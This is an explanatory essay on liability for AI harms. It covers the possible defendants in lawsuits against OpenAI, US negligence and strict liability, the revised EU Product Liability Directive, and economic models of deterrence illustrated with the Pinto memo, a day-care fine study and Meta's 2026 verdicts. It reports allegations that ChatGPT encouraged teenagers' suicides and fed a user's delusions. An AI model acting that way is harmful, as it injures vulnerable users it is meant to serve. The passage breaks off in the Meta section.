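# When AI systems cause harm: do companies absorb liability as a cost, or does it make them design more safely?

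## Who can be made to pay when an AI system causes harm?

Liability rules determine who must pay, and occasionally who may go to prison, when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone. Judges developed most of these rules for factories, cars and defective appliances. Courts are now adapting them to chatbots and software agents, and legislatures are beginning to write new ones. The party that pays is usually a company. Critics argue that a rich company can treat these payments as an operating expense and keep the unsafe design, so some victims are compensated but the next accident is no less likely.

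In a lawsuit from October 2026, for example, the family of Mathias Habib accuses OpenAI of releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, with inadequate safeguards to users too young to handle it. Mathias was 15 and had no history of mental illness. He died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers, among them the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that the chatbot turned the conversation to philosophy without his asking and persuaded him that to live was to suffer and that dying would set him free. They say the police found nothing in his family or emotional life to explain his death. These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage. The lawyers expect it to join a coordinated group of similar suits in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

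### The possible defendants

OpenAI is the obvious defendant because ChatGPT is its own product, which makes it both the developer (the company that builds an AI model) and the deployer (the company that uses the model in a product or service). These are often different companies. If Mathias had been talking to a homework app that another firm had built on an OpenAI model, his parents could have sued that firm, OpenAI or both. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would hold liable whoever had the most power to monitor and steer the system. In her view, this is usually the developer while a technology is young, and more often the deployer or owner as it spreads. Where several companies share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

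Users can also be held responsible for harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a man whose delusions the chatbot allegedly fed. The authorities arrested him and charged him with four felonies for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The plaintiff, suing as Doe, is seeking money from OpenAI. In the Habib case, the user is the person who died, so the user can't be held responsible.

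Some plaintiffs also sue individuals. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide (Tech Justice Law, 2025). The defendants in their *First Amended Complaint* include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

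An employee who does careless work is in principle personally liable, but the employer is also liable, under a rule called *respondeat superior*. If an OpenAI engineer carelessly switched off a safeguard in the course of the job, OpenAI would owe damages for the resulting harm. Lior gives the usual reasons for the rule: the employer can better afford to pay or insure, it has a motive to choose and supervise its employees carefully, and the victim is not left with a claim against someone who has no money. A plaintiff who can collect from the company has little reason to pursue the engineer.

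The company may have an owner. In law a parent (a company that owns another) and its subsidiary (the company it owns) are separate persons, each with its own assets and debts. Under the rule of limited liability, the parent can lose only what it put into the subsidiary, unless a court makes it pay the subsidiary's debts, an exceptional step called veil piercing. Plaintiffs therefore have to work out which company in a group did what, and they tend to name several. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Holdings, and describes OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo. Florida's complaint lists OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI OpCo as separate defendants, which suggests that outsiders cannot easily tell which companies make up the group.

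An AI system cannot be a defendant, because a defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. It also has, in Lior's phrase, "no pockets from which to pay". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to honour the promise. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a California statute has since barred defendants from a similar defence, that they escape civil liability because the AI acted autonomously.

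### What a defendant may owe, and on what ground

If the Habib family wins, the court can award compensatory damages, money to make up for the victim's loss. It may add punitive damages to punish the company and discourage repetition. It might do so, for instance, if the evidence showed that OpenAI knew of the danger and released the product anyway. In the stalking case, Doe is asking for punitive damages and a court order to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy.

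States can also sue. On 14 October 2026, the day the Habib suit reached the court, eight state attorneys general (the states' chief lawyers) sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. A state that wins such a case can typically collect a civil penalty, which a company pays to the state for breaking a law and which doesn't require a criminal conviction. The Habib family would normally receive none of that money.

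Criminal liability requires a prosecutor and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it can lead to prison for a person or a fine for a company. Tech Justice Law's October suits include allegations of manslaughter and aiding suicide, but they were brought by private plaintiffs in civil court. The plaintiffs can win money or an order to change the product, but a win would not send anyone at OpenAI to prison.

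The plaintiffs also need a legal ground for their claim. One such ground is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The Habib family would have to show that OpenAI left out some precaution (anything a company does, at a cost, to make harm less likely or less severe) that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as checking users' ages or breaking off certain conversations. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a lack of due care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

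Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under this rule the family would need to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, and OpenAI could not defend itself by showing how thoroughly it had tested. American courts apply one form of strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, though courts are generally reluctant to add to it.

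Product liability covers injuries from defective products. Here, the family would argue that ChatGPT's design was unsafe or that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture that varies by state. For design defects, it can differ little from negligence. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance many judges follow, recommended a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that this test resembles negligence more than strict liability. The Raine and Carrier complaints plead both strict product liability and negligence, so one claim may survive if the other fails.

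### The argument that paying changes nothing

The critics' case builds on these rules. It has five steps, each open to a different kind of evidence.

1. Nobody can punish the machine. *Moffatt* and the California statute support this, and hardly anyone disputes it.
2. Individuals seldom answer. The evidence here is the record of prosecutions and lawsuits against executives, including how often their companies paid for them under a promise of indemnification (a company's undertaking to cover the legal costs and awards that fall on its officers or staff). Licensed professionals such as doctors offer a comparison, because they do answer personally.
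3. The company pays. This depends on what victims can prove, and on whether the company they reach has money. A subsidiary may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.
4. The payment is small beside what the design earns. The accounts of companies that have paid large damages bear on this, and so does the long history of environmental penalties.
5. The company therefore keeps the design. The most direct test is what AI companies have changed in their products after lawsuits and fines, among them the suits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots.

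The size of the payment alone does not establish the conclusion. A company deciding whether to fix a design has reason to compare the cost of the fix with the claims it would prevent, and can ignore total revenue. Suppose a chatbot earns $1 billion a year and a $2 million safeguard would prevent $5 million in claims. The claims equal half a percent of revenue, but the safeguard would still save the company $3 million. If the safeguard also drives users away, the lost revenue adds to its cost. That possibility matters for ChatGPT because the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement.

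So the critics need a stronger premise about expected liability, which is the sum a company would pay for a harm multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay. If expected liability is smaller than the expected harm, a company can save money by skipping precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost. Economists call this under-deterrence. Whether it occurs depends largely on how likely a victim is to win.

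### Negligence or strict liability in the United States

American law has not resolved who must pay when an AI system causes harm. Most disputes end in a settlement before a judge rules, Lior explained in the Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025), so no consensus has formed on which rule applies. In Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly covers AI developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

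Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of careful AI development are still forming. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

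In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, Lior (2021) urged legislators to adopt strict liability. She answered the objection that only giant companies could bear the cost by arguing that the AI market was concentrating anyway, for other reasons, and that small firms could buy insurance. Her 2024 article adds the historical argument that the tort system tends to begin with strict liability when a technology is new and its dangers are poorly known, then relax toward negligence as experience accumulates.

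She also thinks negligence is too hard to apply to AI for now. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. There is no explicit agreement on any of these three quantities for AI.

Calo is predicting what judges will do and Lior is recommending what lawmakers should do, so both may be right. In practice, their positions may be closer than the labels suggest, because Lior believes courts can often find fault without understanding how a model works internally. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

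Ramakrishnan argues for negligence liability partly because AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back useful models. Negligence also covers accidents in which nobody sold a product, such as when a company uses a model internally or fails to protect it from theft.

He concedes that it can serve victims badly, and one of his examples is a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The family could probably find enough evidence of carelessness in the company's files to reach a jury. But searching the files costs money and the outcome is uncertain, which lowers the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour when it is clearly flawed. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

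Another gap is that negligence law protects people against purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances, so someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim against the developer. The Habib suit avoids this problem because it alleges a death. Tech Justice Law filed two other suits at the same time for people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis, and those suits may be harder to win under negligence law.

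Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule can cover every case. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. The choice of rule also affects whether anyone inside the company has to explain themselves. An essay in Lawfare favours negligence because it focuses on the people who built and managed the system, whereas focusing on the faulty product lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. If so, the rule that makes it easiest for victims to win may also put individual decisions under the least scrutiny.

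### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, settles a question that American courts are still debating by defining software as a product, except for free and open-source software from outside commercial activity. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the previous directive, from 1985. Some older summaries give the date as "after 9 December", the original wording, which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

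A claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must weigh factors including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release. Claimants can be compensated for medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could include psychosis.

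The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, a rule close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury.

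Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, as it may with opaque AI models, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

More companies can also be held liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a developer whose model runs inside another firm's app may be liable. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. No contract, including terms of service, can exclude this liability toward the injured person.

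Companies still have some defences, such as proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time or while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. This defence may appeal to developers of poorly understood systems, but member states can withdraw it for particular categories of product. A company cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived later, through a software update it controlled.

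The EU abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues mention, and national law still largely governs claims based on fault. The revised product directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages or civil penalties. It should therefore raise a developer's expected liability mainly by improving the victim's chance of winning, and much less by increasing the size of the award.

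## When does having to pay damages make a product safer?

Higher expected liability makes a product safer only if it changes which design is cheapest for the company. Economists who study accident law treat this as a choice between spending on precautions and paying damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard model, which Shavell helped develop.

### The choice of precaution

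Let x be the amount a company spends on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident does. The probability falls as spending rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less. Society bears both the cost of the precaution and the expected harm, so the best level of spending is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, a company that always pays damages equal to h has exactly these costs. It therefore chooses the level of precaution that is best for society, even if it cares only about profit. It keeps spending on precaution until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected damages.

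Suppose a safeguard for a chatbot would cost $40 million a year and cut the expected harm to users from $100 million a year to $30 million. The safeguard would lower the total annual cost to society from $100 million to $70 million, which is $40 million for the safeguard plus $30 million of remaining harm. A company that pays for all the harm faces the same totals, so it installs the safeguard and saves $30 million a year.

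This company makes the product safer because it treats damages purely as a cost. The complaint that companies "treat damages as a cost of doing business" is therefore incomplete without the further premise that the cost is too low.

Repeated payments also don't show that something has gone wrong. After installing the safeguard, the company still pays $30 million a year to injured users. If a second safeguard would prevent all the remaining harm but cost $35 million, the company would decline it, and in the model that would be the right decision. An outsider would see the company paying claims every year without changing its design.

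If the company ends up paying for only 40% of the harm, its costs are $40 million without the safeguard and $52 million with it, so it leaves the safeguard out. It saves $12 million, and society as a whole is $30 million worse off. The company breaks even on the safeguard when the share of the harm it pays for, s, satisfies 100s = 40 + 30s, which gives s = 4/7, or about 57%.

| Share of harm paid for | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Cheaper choice |
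|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100m | $40m + $30m = $70m | Install |
| 57% | $57m | $40m + $17m = $57m | Either |
| 40% | $40m | $40m + $12m = $52m | Skip |

More generally, the company buys a precaution if it costs less than s times the harm it prevents. At a share of 40%, it would still have installed this safeguard at any price below $28 million (40% of $70 million). Partial liability therefore has some effect, because it gets the company to take the cheap precautions, though not the expensive ones.

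### Competition, overconfidence and customers

Even full liability produces the right precautions only under ideal conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists many ways in which real industries depart from them, and finds several in frontier AI, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and argues for compulsory insurance.)

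Overconfidence has the same effect as a low share. If the company in the example believes its chatbot is half as dangerous as it is, it compares $50 million with $55 million and skips the safeguard, though it will have to pay for every injury.

When companies race to release products, a precaution can cost a company more than it costs society. Suppose a safeguard delays a release and the company loses $35 million in profit to a rival, raising the safeguard's total cost to the company to $75 million. If the safeguard prevents only $70 million in claims, the company skips it even under full liability. The safeguard would cost society much less than $75 million, because the users who switch to the rival get a similar service. The problem shrinks if the rival faces the same liability and has to delay its own release.

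Customers may give companies some of the incentive for safety that liability doesn't. In Shavell's model, buyers who can see how risky each product is pay less for the risky ones, so companies take proper care even without liability. But if buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a company can't charge more for a safer product, so without liability it would spend nothing on safety.

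AI products are often closer to the second case. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system but cannot see how much its developer invested in accuracy. In their model, only liability gives the developer a reason to invest in it. But a doctor who can pass liability on to the developer has less reason to check the output. The economists find that liability should fall on the doctor only when her checking is critical, and they favour making the developer liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without it.

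Customers have even less reason to demand precautions that protect strangers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails won't pay extra for a version that refuses to write them.

### Why a company may pay for less than the harm it causes

The 40% in the example is an assumption, but ordinary figures can produce a similar share. If the law recognises 80% of the harm, victims sue over 70% of that, and they recover three-quarters of what they sue for, the company pays for 42% of the harm.

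Many victims never sue. They weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the damages they might win, and have no reason to consider the accidents that the threat of a suit would prevent. Shavell gives an example in which an accident does $100 of harm and a suit costs $200. The accident is certain unless the company takes a $1 precaution, which reduces the chance to 1%. Nobody sues, so the company doesn't take the precaution and the $100 of harm occurs. If victims were willing to sue, the company would spend the $1, and the expected cost to society, including lawsuits, would fall to $4. The same may happen when chatbots cause small losses to millions of users.

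Other victims sue but can't prove what caused their injury. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if there is a more than 50% chance that it caused the loss. Suppose that among a chatbot's many users, 60 people would have had a psychotic episode anyway and the chatbot causes 40 more. If nothing distinguishes the cases, there is a 40% chance that the chatbot caused any given one. All 100 claims fail, and the company has no financial reason to prevent the 40. If the chatbot had caused 60 of the 100 episodes, the company would pay too much, because it would also be liable for the 40 that the chatbot didn't cause.

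Courts have sometimes used a proportional rule instead. The company would then pay 40% of each person's loss, so its total payments would equal the harm it caused, but the court has to know how much the product raised the risk. Conversation logs may help to show which cases the product caused. The Habib family's lawyers are trying to rule out other causes by stressing that Mathias had no history of mental illness.

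Damages also leave out some kinds of harm. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, mentions exposure to risk in addition to emotional and financial losses. A user who recovered after a chatbot brought them close to suicide might collect little. Courts sometimes exclude losses because they are hard to estimate. Shavell suggests a rough estimate may be better, since excluding a loss values it at zero.

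Delay lowers the cost further. If a company earns 8% a year on its money, paying $100 million five years after an injury costs it the same as paying about $68 million right away, unless the court adds interest. Confidential settlements compensate the people who sign them, but they can also lower the company's total cost, because other victims may not find out that they have a claim and customers may not find out about the risk. Finally, some companies don't have enough money to pay the damages they owe.

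Other costs of being sued give a company more reason to make its product safer. It has to pay its own lawyers, and publicity about a lawsuit may drive customers away. If the company in the example pays 50 cents in defence costs for every dollar of damages, it spends $60 million without the safeguard and $58 million with it, so it installs the safeguard even though its victims collect damages for only 40% of their harm. Judges and juries also make mistakes, and under a negligence rule a company may take more than the ideal amount of care to guard against a wrong verdict. An estimate that counts only damages will therefore overstate how much companies are under-deterred.

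### Multiplying damages

If only some victims collect, courts can restore the incentive by making each award larger. Under Shavell's rule, an injurer who pays with probability q for a harm h owes total damages of h/q. In the example, q is 0.4, so the multiplier is 1/0.4 = 2.5. A victim who lost $1 million would receive $1 million in compensatory damages and $1.5 million in punitive damages. The company would again expect to pay $100 million without the safeguard and $30 million with it, so it would install the safeguard.

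A multiplier of 1.5 would be enough for this safeguard, because it raises the effective share from 40% to 60%. But the company would still skip worthwhile precautions that cost more per dollar of harm prevented.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. For example, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay more than compensation, but one that causes the same harm in plain view should not, because its victims know whom to sue.

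American law instead puts weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. According to Cooter, the usual state statute allows punitive damages for conduct that is malicious, fraudulent or grossly wrong, and few cases qualify. Juries get so little guidance on the amount that, in awards that were recent as of 1999, punitive damages had ranged from a tenth of compensatory damages to 410,000 times as much.

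Calandrillo (2012) would drop the requirement that conduct be reprehensible and award punitive damages whenever a defendant has previously escaped liability, even through luck. He also warns that enormous awards based only on moral offence can deter too much and raise prices. On his view, a chatbot company might owe punitive damages for mere carelessness because most of its victims never sued, yet owe none for outrageous conduct if every victim collected damages.

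The main practical difficulty is estimating q. A court sees the victims who sue and has to guess how many others did not. If the court applied a multiplier of 5 in the example, the company would expect to pay $2 for every $1 of harm. It would spend up to $140 million on a safeguard that prevents $70 million of harm, or it might withdraw a useful product.

A damages multiplier can also lead a company to focus on the wrong precautions. Suppose families nearly always sue over deaths, while users hardly ever sue over distress. Multiplying the damages for deaths would give the company no reason to reduce distress, unless the same safeguard prevented both.

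Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a corporation may fail as punishment, because the money often comes from shareholders and customers while the employees at fault are no worse off. This objection is weaker when the damages are meant to deter, because deterrence only requires the company's managers to respond to the cost, which they can do even if no one suffers personally.

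### Why a fine's share of revenue does not settle whether it deters

A company's revenue is a poor guide to whether a fine will deter it, just as it is for damages. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might face a $100 million fine for an illegal design, which is 0.2% of its revenue. If the design earns only $60 million more than the legal one, the company is still better off obeying the law, provided it is certain to be caught. A company with $100 million in revenue might face a $10 million fine, a tenth of its revenue, and still break the law because the illegal design earns it $15 million more.

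Whether a fine deters an unsafe design depends on how the expected fine compares with the company's gain from that design. If the large company had only a 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $50 million, and the illegal design would still be profitable. Cooter likewise argues that when the law aims to stop forbidden conduct, the penalty should start from the injurer's gain rather than the victim's loss. Disgorgement (an order to hand over the profit from wrongdoing) leaves the wrongdoer no better off than if it had obeyed the law, so the penalty has to exceed the gain to deter.

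A regulator that can't find out how much a design earns might still reasonably use the company's revenue as a proxy. A feature that keeps users talking for longer may earn a large company far more than a small one, because the large company has more users. If the feature adds profit equal to 1% of revenue, a fine of 0.2% of revenue won't outweigh it.

### Prices and sanctions

In the model of precaution, a company may injure people as long as it pays for the harm. Most people would not accept this for every kind of conduct. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. For example, the law may allow a factory to make noise if it compensates its neighbours, but it forbids reckless driving even if the driver is willing to pay for the damage.

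The two approaches can lead to different designs. Suppose the safeguard in the example costs $90 million and everything else stays the same. A company that pays for all the harm would now pay $100 million in damages without the safeguard, or $120 million with it, counting the safeguard and the remaining damages. It therefore skips the safeguard. On the pricing view this is the right decision, because the safeguard costs more than the $70 million of harm it prevents. If lawmakers instead decide that no company may release a chatbot without the safeguard, damages alone won't make the company comply, because it still saves $20 million by breaking the rule. It would also have to expect a penalty of more than $20 million.

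One argument for prohibition is that money can't make up for some losses. Pricing works well when compensation leaves the victim as well off as before. If a motorist wrecks someone's car, the owner can buy another. But Cooter (1999) observes that a parent may not even be able to make sense of being indifferent between a child's life and a sum of money. No award could put the Habib family back where they were. Cooter argues that "compensatory damages" is a misleading name in such cases, because the real purpose of the payment is to deter people from exposing others to unreasonable risks.

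He still offers a way to calculate it from the precaution that the community expects. If that precaution costs B and lowers the probability of the accident by p, liability should be L = B/p. For example, if people expect a company to spend $100 to reduce the risk of a child's death by 0.0001, L is $100/0.0001, or $1 million. Liability of that amount makes it just worthwhile for the company to meet the standard. The amount is based on how much care people demand, so nobody has to decide what the child's life was worth.

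The best reply in favour of pricing is that even life-saving precautions draw on limited resources. Cooter cites figures from the economist Kip Viscusi showing that the cost per life saved by American regulations ranged from $100,000, for a rule on space heaters, to $72 billion, for a 1987 formaldehyde standard. Moving money from rules like the formaldehyde standard to rules like the one on space heaters would save far more lives. Charging companies the same sum for each death would push them in that direction, while prohibitions drawn up one at a time might not.

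The answer also depends on what courts and regulators can know. In his 1984 article, Cooter favours prices where officials can measure harm more accurately than they can identify the right conduct, and sanctions where the reverse is true. AI products probably give rise to both kinds of case. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a court can add up the losses more easily than it can decide how accurate the chatbot should have been. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, it is much easier to see that the company should have prevented this than to put a figure on the harm.

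Negligence already works somewhat like a sanction, because a company that takes due care owes nothing, while one that falls short may owe for the whole loss. In Shavell's basic model, this jump in liability means damages can be somewhat lower than the harm and still induce the right precaution. Suppose a court would find it negligent to omit the original $40 million safeguard. A company that installs it pays $40 million and owes no damages, while one that skips it owes a share of the full $100 million. The break-even share is therefore 40%, compared with 57% under strict liability.

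That advantage depends on how courts treat causation. If a court can tell which injuries the safeguard would have prevented, the negligent company owes damages only for those, which come to $70 million, and the break-even share returns to 57%. Because a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness as well as harm, the share that victims collect may also be lower than under strict liability.

Negligence also does less to control how widely a company sells a risky product. Once the company has installed the safeguard, users bear the remaining $30 million of harm, and the price of the product doesn't reflect it. Shavell shows that such a product will be too cheap and overused unless people already take the risk into account. Under strict liability, the company would have to cover the $30 million in its price. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court can't observe, such as engineers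 reading early testers' reports carefully.

### The day-care experiment

A penalty that looks like a price might also weaken people's sense that they ought to behave well. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the effect of a small fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. Before the fine, parents faced no penalty for lateness, and the contract did not mention it.

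The researchers recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four centres served as controls. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explaining why.

Parents at the six centres responded to the fine by coming late more often. Late arrivals rose for several weeks, settled at roughly twice their original level, and stayed there after the fine ended. The control centres showed no significant trend.

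| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, but they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that parents learned something from the fine. Beforehand, a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling the child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst that would happen was having to pay 10 shekels, and cancelling it did not bring back the old fear.

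The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy as much of as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, the researchers had to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They find some support in another of their experiments, where people who were promised a tiny payment for each correct answer on IQ test questions did worse than those who were promised nothing.

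An economist might not see the extra lateness as a failure. If 10 shekels covered the cost of the teacher's time, the parents were buying something worth more to them than it cost to provide. But the fines went to the owner, so the teachers, who bore the harm, received no compensation.

The result may not apply to companies. The fine was small, at less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and less than a babysitter's hourly pay, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The parents also knew that the centre would notice if they were late, whereas a company may expect to escape detection. And the parents were individuals who saw the teacher face to face and may have felt guilty about keeping her waiting.

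The explanation based on guilt is the hardest one to apply to a company that already decides by comparing costs, but it might still apply to the people who work there. An engineer could find it harder to argue against a dangerous feature once the finance department has budgeted for the claims.

The explanation based on information doesn't depend on guilt, so it could apply to even the most calculating company. AI developers currently face unsettled law and can't be sure how bad the worst outcome would be. A small fixed penalty could reassure them if it replaced the threat of lawsuits. If victims could still sue for the full harm, developers would learn much less from the penalty about the worst that could happen than the parents learned from the notice on the day-care centre's board.

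## Do large companies in fact treat damages as an operating expense?

Large companies record damages and settlements as expenses in their accounts, like salaries and rent. Critics charge that companies also keep unsafe designs because paying damages is cheaper than fixing them. The critics' most famous evidence is a Ford memo about cars that caught fire.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Ford launched the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, which drew on a 1973 Ford document comparing the cost of reducing fuel leaks with the benefits.

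| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| All benefits | | | $49.5m |
| Modified cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5m |

Many readers concluded that Ford had expected to pay the victims of Pinto fires $49.5 million and had let people burn because fixing the tanks would have cost more.

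Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the document for the federal road safety agency, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The figures covered rollover accidents in cars and light trucks across the American market, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was the agency's estimate of what a traffic death cost society, not Ford's forecast of what it would pay in court.

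The memo is therefore weak evidence that Ford treated damages as an expense. A company doing that would count only the harm it expected to pay for, but this calculation included all the harm, using the government's dollar value for a life. That value was low. If it had been above about $690,000, with the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth making.

The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the best-known Pinto lawsuit, decided without the memo, but it heard more damaging evidence about Ford's crash tests and about ways of protecting the Pinto's fuel tank that would have cost about $2 to $15 a car. In 1978 it awarded a badly burned teenager about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 1981, finding that Ford had put off cheap fixes to protect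 its profits.

So Ford probably did trade safety against cost in designing the Pinto, but it didn't keep the design once the claims arrived. Months after the verdict, it recalled about 1.5 million cars. The safety agency was also pressing Ford to act, and nobody can say how much the verdict influenced the recall.

### Meta's first verdicts of 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented recent example of a rich technology company facing growing liability. Nearly all of that liability concerns social media, and AI models come up only in a small part of one judgment. But the central accusation, that Meta designed its products to hold children's attention and hid the harm, closely resembles the claims against OpenAI.

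| Decision | Sum | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March: misleading the public about risks to children | $375m civil penalty | Meta is challenging it |
| Los Angeles jury: negligent design that harmed one girl | $4.2m from Meta, $1.8m from Google | Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico judge, 6 August: public nuisance | $567m fund | Meta has vowed to appeal |
| Settlement with 48 states, 26 August | Up to about $18bn over ten years | A federal judge has approved the main part |
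| New Mexico judge, 21 October: misleading users about privacy | $25bn civil penalty | Meta is expected to appeal |

The March verdict punished Meta for what it had told the public. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*.

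A judge added $567 million in August, bringing the total Meta owed New Mexico to $942 million. Fortune (2026) called this a small fraction of Meta's annual profit, which was about $60 billion in 2025. But that compares one state's penalty with Meta's worldwide profit, and New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, or 0.6% of the American population. If every state won the same amount per resident, Meta would owe about $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit.

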